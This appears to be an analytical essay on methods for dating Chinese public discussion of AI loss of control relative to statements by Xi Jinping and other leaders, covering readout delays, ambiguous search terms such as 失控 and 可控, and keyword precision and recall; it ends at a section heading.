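# Measuring whether Chinese discussion of AI loss of control followed or preceded leadership statements

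## What it means for discussion to follow or precede the leadership

AI loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that prominent Chinese computer scientists and policy advisers began to discuss dangers of this kind in public around 2020. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, raised the subject later. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had given a broader warning about future technologies in January.

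On these dates, the scientists spoke years before the leaders, but that does not settle whether Chinese discussion of the risk follows or precedes the leadership. A few professors may talk for years with little effect, and others may join in only after a leader speaks. Leaders may also form a view in private long before they publish it. Some of the professors who spoke early also advise the government, so describing them as outsiders who preceded the state is at best half true.

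The order affects what foreign readers can infer from Chinese articles about loss of control. If experts and newspapers take up the subject only after Xi has, their articles are weak evidence of what the writers believe. If experts raise it first and leaders then adopt their words, an expert's article may be a clue to later policy.

Here, a leadership statement is a dated public text by Xi, another member of the Politburo Standing Committee, or a top Party body. Risk discussion means public Chinese texts by anyone below that level that treat AI loss of control as a real possibility.

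### Who speaks, and under what limits

The Politburo, the Party's command body, has twenty-four members, and a smaller Standing Committee within it makes the day-to-day decisions, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary*. Both meet behind closed doors. Afterwards the public gets at most a readout, an official summary that is often the only record of what a leader said. DigiChina's earlier *Forum* on the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI noted that the fullest public account was a Xinhua report. A readout's publication date is known, but outsiders cannot tell from the readout when the leader came to hold the view.

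That April meeting was a study session, a format the Politburo has used since 2002. An expert lectures, often ending with "work recommendations", and the general secretary closes with a speech. In *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, Hart (2021) counted 151 sessions up to June 2021, about eight a year.

Analysts differ on the purpose of the lectures at Politburo study sessions. The Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes the sessions as a way for the Politburo to obtain inputs and refine its thinking, as well as to align the Party behind a position. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk describes a more scripted process, in which Party functionaries pick the expert and revise the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities, with as many as three dress rehearsals. One lecturer from 2013 said his preparation took over three months. A lecture prepared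 this way seems unlikely to change minds in the room. If the ChinaTalk account is right, the view behind a study session predates the session's published date by some months.

The ministries and regulators below the leaders compete with one another. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes AI policy as passing through a funnel with four layers: events in the world, Xi's priorities and Party ideology, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue, and finally the bureaucracies. Proposals move back and forth between these layers rather than passing through in a fixed order. When Sheehan wrote, Xi had set the general direction of AI rules and left most of the content to others, and many provisions had originated with think tanks and academics.

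*People's Daily* is the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee and does not operate like a newspaper in a country with a free press. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) draws on a former commentary editor's account of the 1980s to describe how top officials assigned subjects, set limits and revised drafts. The most important editorials needed the general secretary's approval. Lingua Sinica's *Xi Jinping*, a review of the paper's 2025 headlines, describes the paper as consensus-based and highly repetitive, and treats the repetition as deliberate. For example, six handshakes at one summit became six front-page reports. A rise in *People's Daily* articles on AI risk therefore reflects what the Party wants its officials to hear, and is closer to a leadership statement than to independent opinion.

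Commercial media work under lighter scrutiny and have to make money, though Chan and Zhong, citing earlier research, add that commercialisation has not produced more diverse political voices. Media, companies and individuals also publish articles through WeChat official accounts, which are public channels on the country's main messaging app. A wide range of authors write there, but the authorities can close their accounts. Lingua Sinica reports that China shut down at least ten WeChat accounts on the eve of one International Women's Day. Sheehan notes that rules from 2021 also require platforms to manually adjust their lists of hot topics to reflect government priorities. A topic's popularity on a Chinese platform therefore reflects some mixture of what readers want and what officials want them to see.

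Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says roughly that experts have considerable leeway within their own field until top-level policy settles on a clear opinion. After that, savvy people avoid contradicting it, and a prominent figure may simply repeat a message on instruction. The leeway also depends on the subject. It is extremely narrow on Taiwan, but Sheehan found the debate on AI regulation unusually open, perhaps because the questions are technical and new and the ministries have no entrenched interests to defend yet. A professor's warning from 2021 is therefore better evidence of what that professor thought than the same sentence would be in August 2026, after Xi had spoken.

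### Four explanations and the order each predicts

**Licence.** After leaders speak, others may feel free or obliged to speak too. According to RAND, the Party sends set phrases, called *tifa*, through the propaganda system as directives to the bureaucracy. Officials study the general secretary's remarks and cite them, sometimes much later. Hart found, for example, that blockchain guidelines from June 2021 referred to Xi's study-session speech of October 2019. The press can respond faster. Science and Technology Daily published experts' responses to his remarks at the January 2026 session within two weeks, in *Industries of the Future to Be Boosted* (2026). If licence is the main mechanism, risk discussion should rise after a leadership statement and use the leader's wording.

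Discussion may precede leadership statements because experts persuade leaders. In that case, expert texts should appear first, followed by documents from advisory bodies and ministries and then a leadership statement, with the later texts reusing the experts' wording. The best example comes from Sheehan. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology called for people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In October 2023 Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same phrase.

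Other apparent borrowings are more doubtful. The April 2025 readout described AI as a possible public good for humanity, a phrase that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in DigiChina, traced to a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists meeting in Venice. But ChinaTalk pointed out that Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, while the scientists meant work on its safety, and that he said "international" where they said "global". The same readout called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI found similar mechanisms both in the 2021 ethics guidelines, which came from experts, and in a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan, a routine government document.

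**Shared event.** Leaders and experts may both react to an outside event rather than to each other. Sheehan dates the acceleration of Chinese debate to the first half of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Such an event is a confounder, a third factor that affects both series and makes one look like the cause of the other. It is especially misleading here because the two sides react at different speeds. A scientist can comment within a week, while a Politburo study session takes months to prepare. This difference would repeatedly put experts ahead of leaders, even if no leader read their work.

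In the **groundwork** account, the leadership decides in private, and Party media prepare readers before the public statement. Chan and Zhong used this idea to build an index that forecasts policy changes from changes in what *People's Daily* puts on its front page, which often come months earlier. Their example is a May 1978 article, "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which foreshadowed that December's economic reforms. They concede that the index may miss changes the government does not want to publicise in advance. If the groundwork account is right, discussion of loss of control should increase in Party outlets shortly before the leader's statement, but not in other outlets.

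Two commentaries on AI appeared under pen names shortly before Xi's keynote on 17 July 2026. On 14 July, *People's Daily* published Huan Yu Ping (2026), which announced the keynote and asked how AI could stay under humanity's control. The next day, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"). Wen Ping's essay closes by quoting remarks that Xi had made on 8 July, so it precedes one leadership statement and follows another. Wen Ping worries that people will hand their judgement over to algorithms, but does not use the term "loss of control".

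A single event can fit more than one explanation. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reported that China's minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 on six main risks from AI. The essay appeared about eight weeks after Xi's speech, which fits the licence explanation. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported at about the same time that warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic had drawn attention in China. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* linked the minister's warning to the hacking ability of the leading models. These two reports fit the shared-event explanation at least as well as the essay's timing fits licence.

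### Three things one can date

The start of the discussion can mean when the earliest qualifying text appeared, when the volume of discussion began to grow, or when the range of speakers widened beyond AI scientists.

Different measures can give different but correct answers about the same articles. Suppose, hypothetically, that six professors together publish two articles a month from 2021. In 2023 a foreign product attracts wide attention, and the monthly total climbs to thirty, nearly all by scientists and technology reporters. In 2026 a leader speaks. The total hardly changes, but police officials, provincial newspapers and banks now write a third of the articles. Measured by first mention, discussion preceded the leader by five years, but the rise in volume followed the foreign product, and the range of speakers widened only after the leader spoke.

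Each measure also has its own weakness. The date of first mention depends on what counts as discussing loss of control. Huang Tiejun, later president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might surpass humans. According to Logogram, he was mostly hopeful, though unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". Counting that article gives a starting date of 2015, but a researcher who requires a sustained treatment of the danger will probably choose the 2021 paper on risks from artificial general intelligence that Huang wrote with the computer scientist Gao Wen and others.

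Volume has a different problem, because commentary on a speech adds to the count. Three days after the Shanghai keynote, CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) presented an academic's explanation of it. Items like this raise the count without adding anything new about the risk. The range of speakers is probably the most useful of the three measures for assessing the licence explanation, but it takes the most work to establish because somebody has to record who wrote each text and in what capacity.

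| Explanation | First mention | Growth in volume | Wider range of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A few experts may come early | After the leadership statement | After the statement, officials especially |
| Persuasion | Experts, well before leaders | Among experts, before the statement | Advisers, then ministries, then leaders |
| Shared event | Either side, soon after the event | After the event, faster among experts | After the event, even if leaders stay silent |
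| Groundwork | Party media, before the leader's public words | In Party media first, elsewhere afterwards | Party commentators first, others afterwards |

An early expert mention, taken alone, is compatible with every row.

### Why coming first is not influence

Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018 and co-wrote the paper on catastrophic risk in 2021. Sheehan reasonably treats the paper as notable because of Gao's standing in political circles. But the lecture came about three years before the paper, and the public record does not show whether he raised loss of control in it. He may have persuaded his audience then, in a later conversation, or not at all. The Party may also have picked him because his outlook already suited it, which is how ChinaTalk thinks it generally chooses lecturers.

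The dates of public texts cannot safely be used even to rule explanations out. An effect cannot come before its cause, but the cause may be a private decision with no public date. Under the groundwork explanation, such a decision leads to a newspaper article that appears before the speech it prepares for.

Whether discussion came first can also depend on whether an adviser counts as a scientist or as part of the state. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs the ministry committee that produced the 2021 norms. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warning that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. He has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, though ChinaTalk does not list AI among the subjects, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. If he counts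 as a scientist, the 2021 norms are risk discussion that preceded Xi's 2023 initiative by two years. But the experts lose their lead on a phrase in the norms if he counts as part of the state, because one part of the government then used it before another did.

He is not a rare exception. Sheehan observes that academics, more than company executives, tend to fill China's government advisory bodies. An adviser may hear what leaders are about to say and publish first, which would look like influence from outside. It is better to label advisers as a separate group and run every comparison twice, once with them among the experts and once without, than to drop them from the data. If experts do persuade leaders, they do it through these advisers.

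## Dating the leadership statements

Determining whether Chinese discussion of AI loss of control preceded leadership statements requires a date for those statements. There are at least eleven candidate statements between October 2018 and July 2026. They range from naming the risk to barely mentioning it, and in one case the important phrase became public four months after Xi said it.

### From "controllable" to "human control"

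The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. According to Xinhua's readout of the same day, Xi told officials to study and prevent the technology's potential risks and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). It seems too generous to count this as the leadership's first statement on loss of control, which would put it ahead of nearly all the expert texts. The State Council had used the same three adjectives in its AI development plan of July 2017, and Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In that last sense, a chip is controllable if no foreign government can withhold it, regardless of how the software on it behaves.

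The next candidate is weaker. On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. According to the readout, it asked officials to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks, but it did not specify which risks.

The first leadership statement on human control in the record dates from 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. Under the text, which the Cyberspace Administration published that day, developers should make AI more explainable and predictable and ensure that it always remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). Xi did not read this sentence out at the forum, but it seems fair to list it under his name because he has since treated the document as his own. In his Shanghai keynote of 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build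 a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he listed what China had done "since I proposed" the initiative.

Li Qiang, the premier and second-ranking leader, told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024 that human beings must control the machines instead of having the machines control them. Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reported the remark within hours. Li went a little further than the initiative, which had asked for human control without mentioning that machines might control people, but he did so in a slogan and to a foreign audience.

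On 18 July 2024 the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, adopted a long decision on reform, which Xinhua published three days later. One clause commits the Party to establishing a system for supervising AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause appears in a passage on public safety, close to food, medicines and biosecurity, and contains nothing about machines escaping human control. Yet no other statement on the list binds officials as firmly, because a Party decision, unlike a speech in Davos, is an instruction to the whole bureaucracy. The decision is probably the right starting point for a researcher who wants to know when officials acquired a reason to work on AI safety, but July 2024 is a poor choice for dating the idea of loss of control.

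The warning from early 2025 came on 21 January in Davos, when Ding Xuexiang answered a question about AI from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. Ding was then a vice-premier and, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, which published a transcript of his answer, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Cao (2025), in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, quotes him comparing AI to driving on a fast road without control over the brakes. Cao also writes that Ding wanted AI to be an "Ali Baba's cave" rather than a "Pandora's box" of uncontrollable risks. The word "uncontrollable" is outside the quotation marks, so it may be Cao's own, and a careful coder would not attribute it to Ding.

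On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and Xinhua reported on it the next day. Xi repeated his 2018 formula, "safe, reliable and controllable", and added a reference to unprecedented risks and a call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to DigiChina, outsiders know the 2018 session, too, mainly through Xinhua. That dependence matters because of what happened the following January.

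### The phrase that took four months to appear

The study session of 30 January 2026 was about "future industries", including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines with bodies. Xinhua published the readout on 31 January. In the bilingual version from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, titled *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi's entire remark about danger is "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险).

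On 1 June, after a delay of 122 days, *Qiushi* printed the speech itself, translated as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). Where the readout mentions only related risks, the full Chinese text lists loss of control of technology (技术失控), breakdown of ethical norms and misuse of data. The advance publicity on 31 May left out the phrase "loss of control". CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English service, announced the article, and Xinhua published a long summary in Chinese that includes the systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response but omits the risks they are meant to address.

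A researcher who coded the readout in February would therefore have wrongly recorded that Xi had not mentioned loss of control. The data for October 2018, April 2023 and April 2025 may contain the same mistake, because outsiders depend mainly on summaries of those meetings. The January case shows that a word's absence from a readout is weak evidence that nobody in the room used it, though it does not show that Xi used the term at the other meetings.

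A smaller worry is that 30 January is too early a date for the phrase. *Qiushi* labels its text as the speech given that day, but its editors had the text for four months and no recording is public, so outsiders cannot rule out that the editors added the phrase. If they did, it dates from between January and June.

Some people knew the phrase well before 1 June. Politburo members heard the speech, presumably along with that day's lecturer, Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Other officials may have received it through internal channels. If one of them published an article on loss of control in March 2026, the public dates would make that person appear to precede Xi by three months, when they had actually followed him by one or two.

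Li Qiang's next statement may be an example of this. On 24 June 2026, at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, Li spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses" and warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Star's *Li* (2026). Those two risks come first on Xi's January list, in the same order. Going by the public dates, Li followed Xi by 23 days, but Li sits on the Standing Committee and had probably known the wording for almost five months. The resemblance suggests that "loss of control of technology" was by then a set phrase among the leaders, and that Li was repeating an agreed line rather than expressing a personal fear.

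Li's speech was at least published without delay. The State Council posted the English translation on its website just before ten that evening (Li, 2026, *Full text of Li Qiang's address at opening plenary*), and the foreign ministry posted the speech the following afternoon (Li, 2026, *Address by H.E. Li Qiang*).

### Xi's two speeches in July

On 8 July Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing. Xinhua released the full text the same day, and Hubei Daily (2026) printed it the next day. The last of his six points was about ethics and security in science. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑) was increasingly apparent. He asked for technology to stay safe and controllable, but did not use the term "loss of control".

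*Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), published two days later by the consultancy Trivium China, nonetheless describes Xi's tone as having moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". This reading relies heavily on one metaphor. A double-edged sword is also useful to its owner, and Xi did not point to any harm that AI had already done. Still, Trivium could notice the line only because it had the full speech. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits it, as does the Chinese news summary on the same page as the full text in Hubei Daily.

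Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of his keynote was about development, open-source software and help for poorer countries, including 5,000 training places over five years. Near the beginning he asked how people should get along with machines that think. In the second of his four "observations", which dealt with risk, he called AI a trusted tool for humanity, asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously, and listed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response as remedies. He then repeated the 2023 initiative's phrase about human control, using exactly the same Chinese characters.

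The term "loss of control" appears separately, and only once, in the closing paragraphs of the speech. In the official English, Xi asks governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese is slightly stronger because it adds that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures for preventing loss of control (防范失控). He does not describe the measures or what losing control would look like. The sentence does not specify what escapes whose control, though given the context, he almost certainly means AI.

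Arcesati describes this as Xi's first known mention specific to AI. Those qualifiers are necessary because Li had spoken of losing control of technology in June, the January remark was not specific to AI, and the readouts may have left out earlier mentions. She adds that Xi said it in a public speech to both China and the world, whereas his fullest earlier remarks on AI had come from study sessions.

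She thinks he probably used the term to mean AI systems misbehaving. But it isn't clear to her that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The best clue she offers is the word "inherent", which may refer to flaws in the design of the models themselves rather than harms from their use.

Arcesati's other piece of evidence is an essay in *Qiushi*. She thinks that the essay, taken at face value, suggests the Party is leaning towards a wider idea of human control, one that includes people keeping their own judgement and power in a world full of AI, while Western debates stress extinction caused by a superintelligence. She dates the essay to the day before the speech, but it is very likely Wen Ping's, which came out two days before. The one-day difference wouldn't affect a monthly count, but it could matter in a daily series around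 the speech, since the groundwork explanation depends on what Party media printed that week.

In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focused more on the position of the risk passage than on its wording. She writes that leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only dutifully, and that Xi had now placed it prominently. She sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in this speech and the one of 8 July. The order of points supports her only for the 17 July speech, where risk came second of four. On 8 July it came last of six, as it had come last of five in January.

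Lu argues that officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she says, China has to engage with what other countries fear if it wants to lead on AI governance. If this explains the shift, Xi was responding to China's own technical progress and to opinion abroad, and Chinese experts could have raised the issue years before him without influencing him. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, also writing in the forum, expects the shift to bring more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

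Summaries of this speech also left things out. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a short report from the same morning, mentions human control but neither inherent risks nor loss of control. The longer account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), mentions the inherent risks but also omits the sentence about loss of control. Someone who relied on these two reports, the January readout, the notice of 31 May and the English report of 8 July would find no mention by Xi of loss of control in 2026. Editors may well have just cut for length. Whatever the reason, these omissions make the leaders look later than they were, and so make everybody else look earlier by comparison.

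### Ranking the statements by directness

The table orders the eleven statements by how directly they name AI loss of control. "Delay" is the time between the statement and the first public text containing the words shown.

| How direct | Speaker and date | Form | Wording on risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control, of AI | Xi, 17 July 2026 | Public speech | "Forestall loss of control" | None |
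| Names loss of control, of technology | Li Qiang, 24 June 2026 | Public speech | "Losing control of technology" | None |
| | Xi, 30 January 2026 | Speech at closed study session | "Loss of control of technology" | 122 days |
| Speaks of human control | Li Qiang, 16 January 2024 | Public speech | Humans must control machines, not the reverse | None |
| | Xi, 18 October 2023 | Government initiative | AI always under human control | None |
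| | Ding Xuexiang, 21 January 2025 | Answer to a question | A fast road without control of the brakes | None |
| Asks for "controllable" technology | Xi, 8 July 2026 | Public speech | "Double-edged sword"; safe and controllable | None |
| | Xi, 25 April 2025 | Readout of study session | Unprecedented risks; safe, reliable and controllable | 1 day |
| | Xi, 31 October 2018 | Readout of study session | Potential risks; safe, reliable and controllable | None |
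| Mentions risk or safety only | Central Committee, 18 July 2024 | Party decision | A system for supervising AI safety | 3 days |
| | Politburo, 28 April 2023 | Readout of meeting | Guard against risks | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. Li's June speech ranks above Xi's January one because Li was discussing the pace of technology and had just credited AI with faster innovation, so he clearly had AI in mind. Ding's statement could rank lower, since brakes are a metaphor and he was explaining how to develop AI with confidence as much as what to fear. The table doesn't rank statements by political weight, which would put the Central Committee's decision at the top instead of near the bottom.

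### What changes with the starting date

If the leadership's statement is dated to 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the initiative, Chinese discussion of loss of control appears to have mostly followed it. The ethics norms and the paper on catastrophic risk, both from 2021, show that a few specialists were earlier. But Xue Lan's paper with Hinton and Bengio appeared about a week after the initiative, and the scientists' statement from Venice, the first national AI safety governance framework and the revised emergency plan all followed in the next year and a half.

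If the leadership statement is dated to July 2024 instead, Xue's paper falls on the other side of it. In this ordering, well-known scientists spoke first, the Party then adopted a decision, and the governance framework followed less than two months later, which looks very much like officials carrying out an instruction. The persuasion explanation predicts roughly this order.

If the starting date is 17 July 2026, everything mentioned so far in this comparison came before the leader spoke. Only commentary on the speech and texts such as the state security minister's September essay came after. Discussion then seems to have preceded the leadership by about five years, although the texts are the same in all three cases. A few prominent texts are not a representative sample, but a full count would have the same problem, because a later starting date puts more of the discussion before it.

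One problem is that it is easy to count a professor as discussing loss of control for worrying about very capable machines, but to count Xi only from the day he said 失控. This biases the comparison toward finding that experts came first, so the same threshold has to apply to both sides. If asking for human control is enough, the leadership's date is October 2023, and the 2021 norms came earlier. If "controllable" is enough, the date moves back to October 2018, and Xi precedes the norms by almost three years. If only the explicit term counts, expert texts without it also have to be excluded, however much alarm they express.

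A sensible study would fix its threshold before looking at the counts and report results for more than one starting date. October 2023 and July 2026 are the obvious starting dates for studying wording, with July 2024 as a separate test of what officials did once they had an instruction. Studying the explicit term also requires a date for January's speech, which depends on whose behaviour is being measured. Newspaper readers and most academics could respond only to what *Qiushi* printed on 1 June. For Politburo members and advisers who may have seen the speech, 30 January is the safer date.

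The four dates in 2026 fall within 47 days. *Qiushi* printed Xi's January speech on 1 June, Li spoke on 24 June, and Xi spoke again on 8 and 17 July. If articles on loss of control became more common that summer, a monthly count could not show which of these four events the increase followed.

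## Turning Chinese text into a series

A weekly count would at least put those four statements into four different weeks. To produce one, a researcher needs a fixed archive, a list of search terms, a way to discard irrelevant hits, a total of all AI articles to divide by, and a hand-coded sample. Keeping daily dates alongside the weekly totals also helps, because Huan Yu Ping's commentary and Xi's Shanghai keynote fall in the same week.

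### Choosing the archive

The print edition of *People's Daily* is probably the easiest Chinese source to count. According to China Media Project's *CMP Discourse Tracker #01* (2024), the paper has twenty pages on weekdays and eight at weekends, and its structure hardly changes. A daily count would dip every weekend for reasons unrelated to AI, which is a good reason to count by week. The parent company also oversees 34 periodicals and a website, People's Daily Online, according to Lingua Sinica, and a search that mixes these with the print edition will produce a less stable series.

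WeChat is harder to count. Wang and Fan (2019), in *Censored on WeChat*, put the number of registered public accounts at more than 20 million. Their University of Hong Kong project, WeChatscope, follows over 4,000 of these accounts and keeps adding more. Raw totals from a growing sample go up even if interest in AI hasn't changed, so a researcher has to choose a list of accounts at the start and keep to it.

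The archive also has to begin before the leadership statements it is compared with. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents, includes 2.98 million negative Chinese news articles related to AI, dated from October 2023 to December 2025. It starts in the month when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, so it cannot show whether discussion was already rising before then. Because it holds only negative news, it also lacks a count of all AI articles to use as a denominator.

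### Terms with more than one meaning

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) counted it 196 times in a set of Chinese AI policy texts, against 371 for "artificial intelligence". The word is so common that an increase in its use could have almost any cause. Sheehan notes that China's early rules on algorithms required *anquan* evaluations meant to stop politically sensitive and otherwise harmful content. An English codebook can separate the word's different meanings. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), for example, has one category for danger to people's lives and another for attacks on AI systems, but a Chinese journalist may write *anquan* for both.

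Some analysts have nonetheless drawn conclusions from counts of the word *anquan* (security) alone. According to Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, they saw that it appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, and inferred that security had gained importance over other policies. Wang considers this a mistake and recommends tracking set phrases across many publications instead. His example, "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全), appeared 40 times in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021.

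Searching for a set phrase returns few false hits. But officials repeat such phrases word for word, so a researcher who searches only for Xi's wording will mostly find people repeating Xi, and will conclude that discussion follows the leadership.

失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", looks like a better choice, though journalists also use it for cars and prices. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a plain search for 失控 also matches 损失控制, "controlling losses", an ordinary phrase in insurance and investment. An article about an insurer's new AI tool could match for that reason alone.

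Even in articles about AI, writers do not agree on what the term covers. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary proposes that the term apply when either the system does not pursue the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The second condition is close to the meaning used here, but the first seems to include ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong train time.

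The same glossary quotes two passages from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 that show why 失控 is an unreliable search term. The first describes AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, but it uses the phrase "escaping human control" (脱离人类控制) instead of 失控. The second is about terrorists learning from AI how to make weapons, and it uses 失控 to describe that knowledge getting out of control. A search of whole documents would still find the framework, because it uses 失控 for runaway AI elsewhere. But a search of newspapers would miss an article that quoted only the first passage and count one that quoted only the second.

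**可控** (*kekong*), "controllable", is worse, given the political and national meanings that Arcesati pointed out. The framework uses it both for keeping a model's output within the rules and for keeping AI under human control. The same two characters also appear in 不可控, "uncontrollable", and in 可控核聚变, "controlled nuclear fusion". Xi's January study session covered fusion as well as AI, so articles about it could easily produce hits for the fusion term.

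**通用人工智能** literally means "general artificial intelligence". It can refer to AGI, usually understood as AI able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, or merely to AI with many uses. English-language writers disagreed about which meaning the Politburo intended in its April 2023 readout. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, wrote that "AGI" had apparently appeared in a statement attributed to Xi for the first time. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that the leaders had publicly raised concerns about AGI's potential risks. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, used the literal translation and added that "general-purpose" is sometimes the right one. He also cites the state-run Economic Daily, which defined the term as AI with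 universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. That sounds like more than a versatile chatbot, though it does not require human-level ability.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, whom Kuo interviewed for The Diplomat, consider the question settled. They have studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and say that authors use the Chinese term and "AGI" interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence about AI documents in general, but weaker for one clause in a readout on the economy. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) applies the AGI reading as far back as the State Council's 2017 plan, which would put official interest in AGI six years before the disputed readout.

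The term "AGI" is useful for finding articles about AI, but it should never count as evidence of worry about loss of control, because people can want AGI without fearing it.

### From hits to a share

Precision is the share of keyword hits that a reader judges to be about the thing being measured. Recall is the share of all relevant articles that the keywords find. Keyword share is the number of articles containing the term divided by the number of all articles on AI in the same period.

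In an invented example, the word 失控 appears in 200 AI articles one week and 300 the next. Reading them shows that 15% of the first week's articles are about losing control of AI, but only 10% of the second week's are, perhaps because a self-driving car crashed. Both weeks therefore have 30 relevant articles, although the raw count rose by half.

| Invented figures | Week 1 | Week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
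| Hits for 失控 | 200 | 300 | Up 50% |
| Precision | 15% | 10% | Down a third |
| Relevant articles | 30 | 30 | None |
| All AI articles | 4,000 | 6,000 | Up 50% |
| Keyword share | 5% | 5% | None |
| Relevant articles as a share of AI articles | 0.75% | 0.5% | Down a third |

Raw hits rose sharply, but the number of relevant articles did not change, and their share of AI coverage fell. Which row to use depends on the question. The number of relevant articles shows how much readers could find on the subject, and their share shows whether the subject became a larger part of AI coverage. Dividing by all AI articles is especially important around events such as the World AI Conference, when the press writes more about every aspect of AI.

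Requiring the risk word and "AI" to appear in the same article still leaves false hits. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) gives the example of an article in which "threat" referred to government actions against universities, and AI came up only in a remark about its beneficial use. Requiring both words in the same sentence would remove many such cases, but would also miss articles that name AI in one sentence and the danger in the next.

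Reading a sample of hits gives an estimate of precision, but the estimate is rough if the sample is small. If 10 of 100 sampled hits are relevant, the true precision could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. For a week with 1,000 hits, that is roughly 55 to 175 relevant articles. If a week has only 200 or 300 hits, it makes more sense to read them all.

Recall is harder to measure because the missed articles are not in the search results. Suppose the second invented week really had 50 relevant articles and the search found 30 of them, for a recall of 60%. The other 20 are scattered among 5,700 AI articles without the keyword, so someone who read 300 of those at random would expect to find about one. An easier test is to collect texts already known to discuss the risk and count how many contain the keywords. This probably overstates recall, since well-known texts tend to use the most familiar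 terms.

If precision and recall stay the same throughout, errors barely affect the dating, because they shrink or inflate every week's count by the same proportion. Changes in either can distort the dating, so the researcher needs hand-coded samples from several periods, including some before and after each leadership statement. *Noise Pollution* (2023), which reviewed studies from several disciplines, found that validating search terms at all is far from standard practice.

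### Discussion that uses other words

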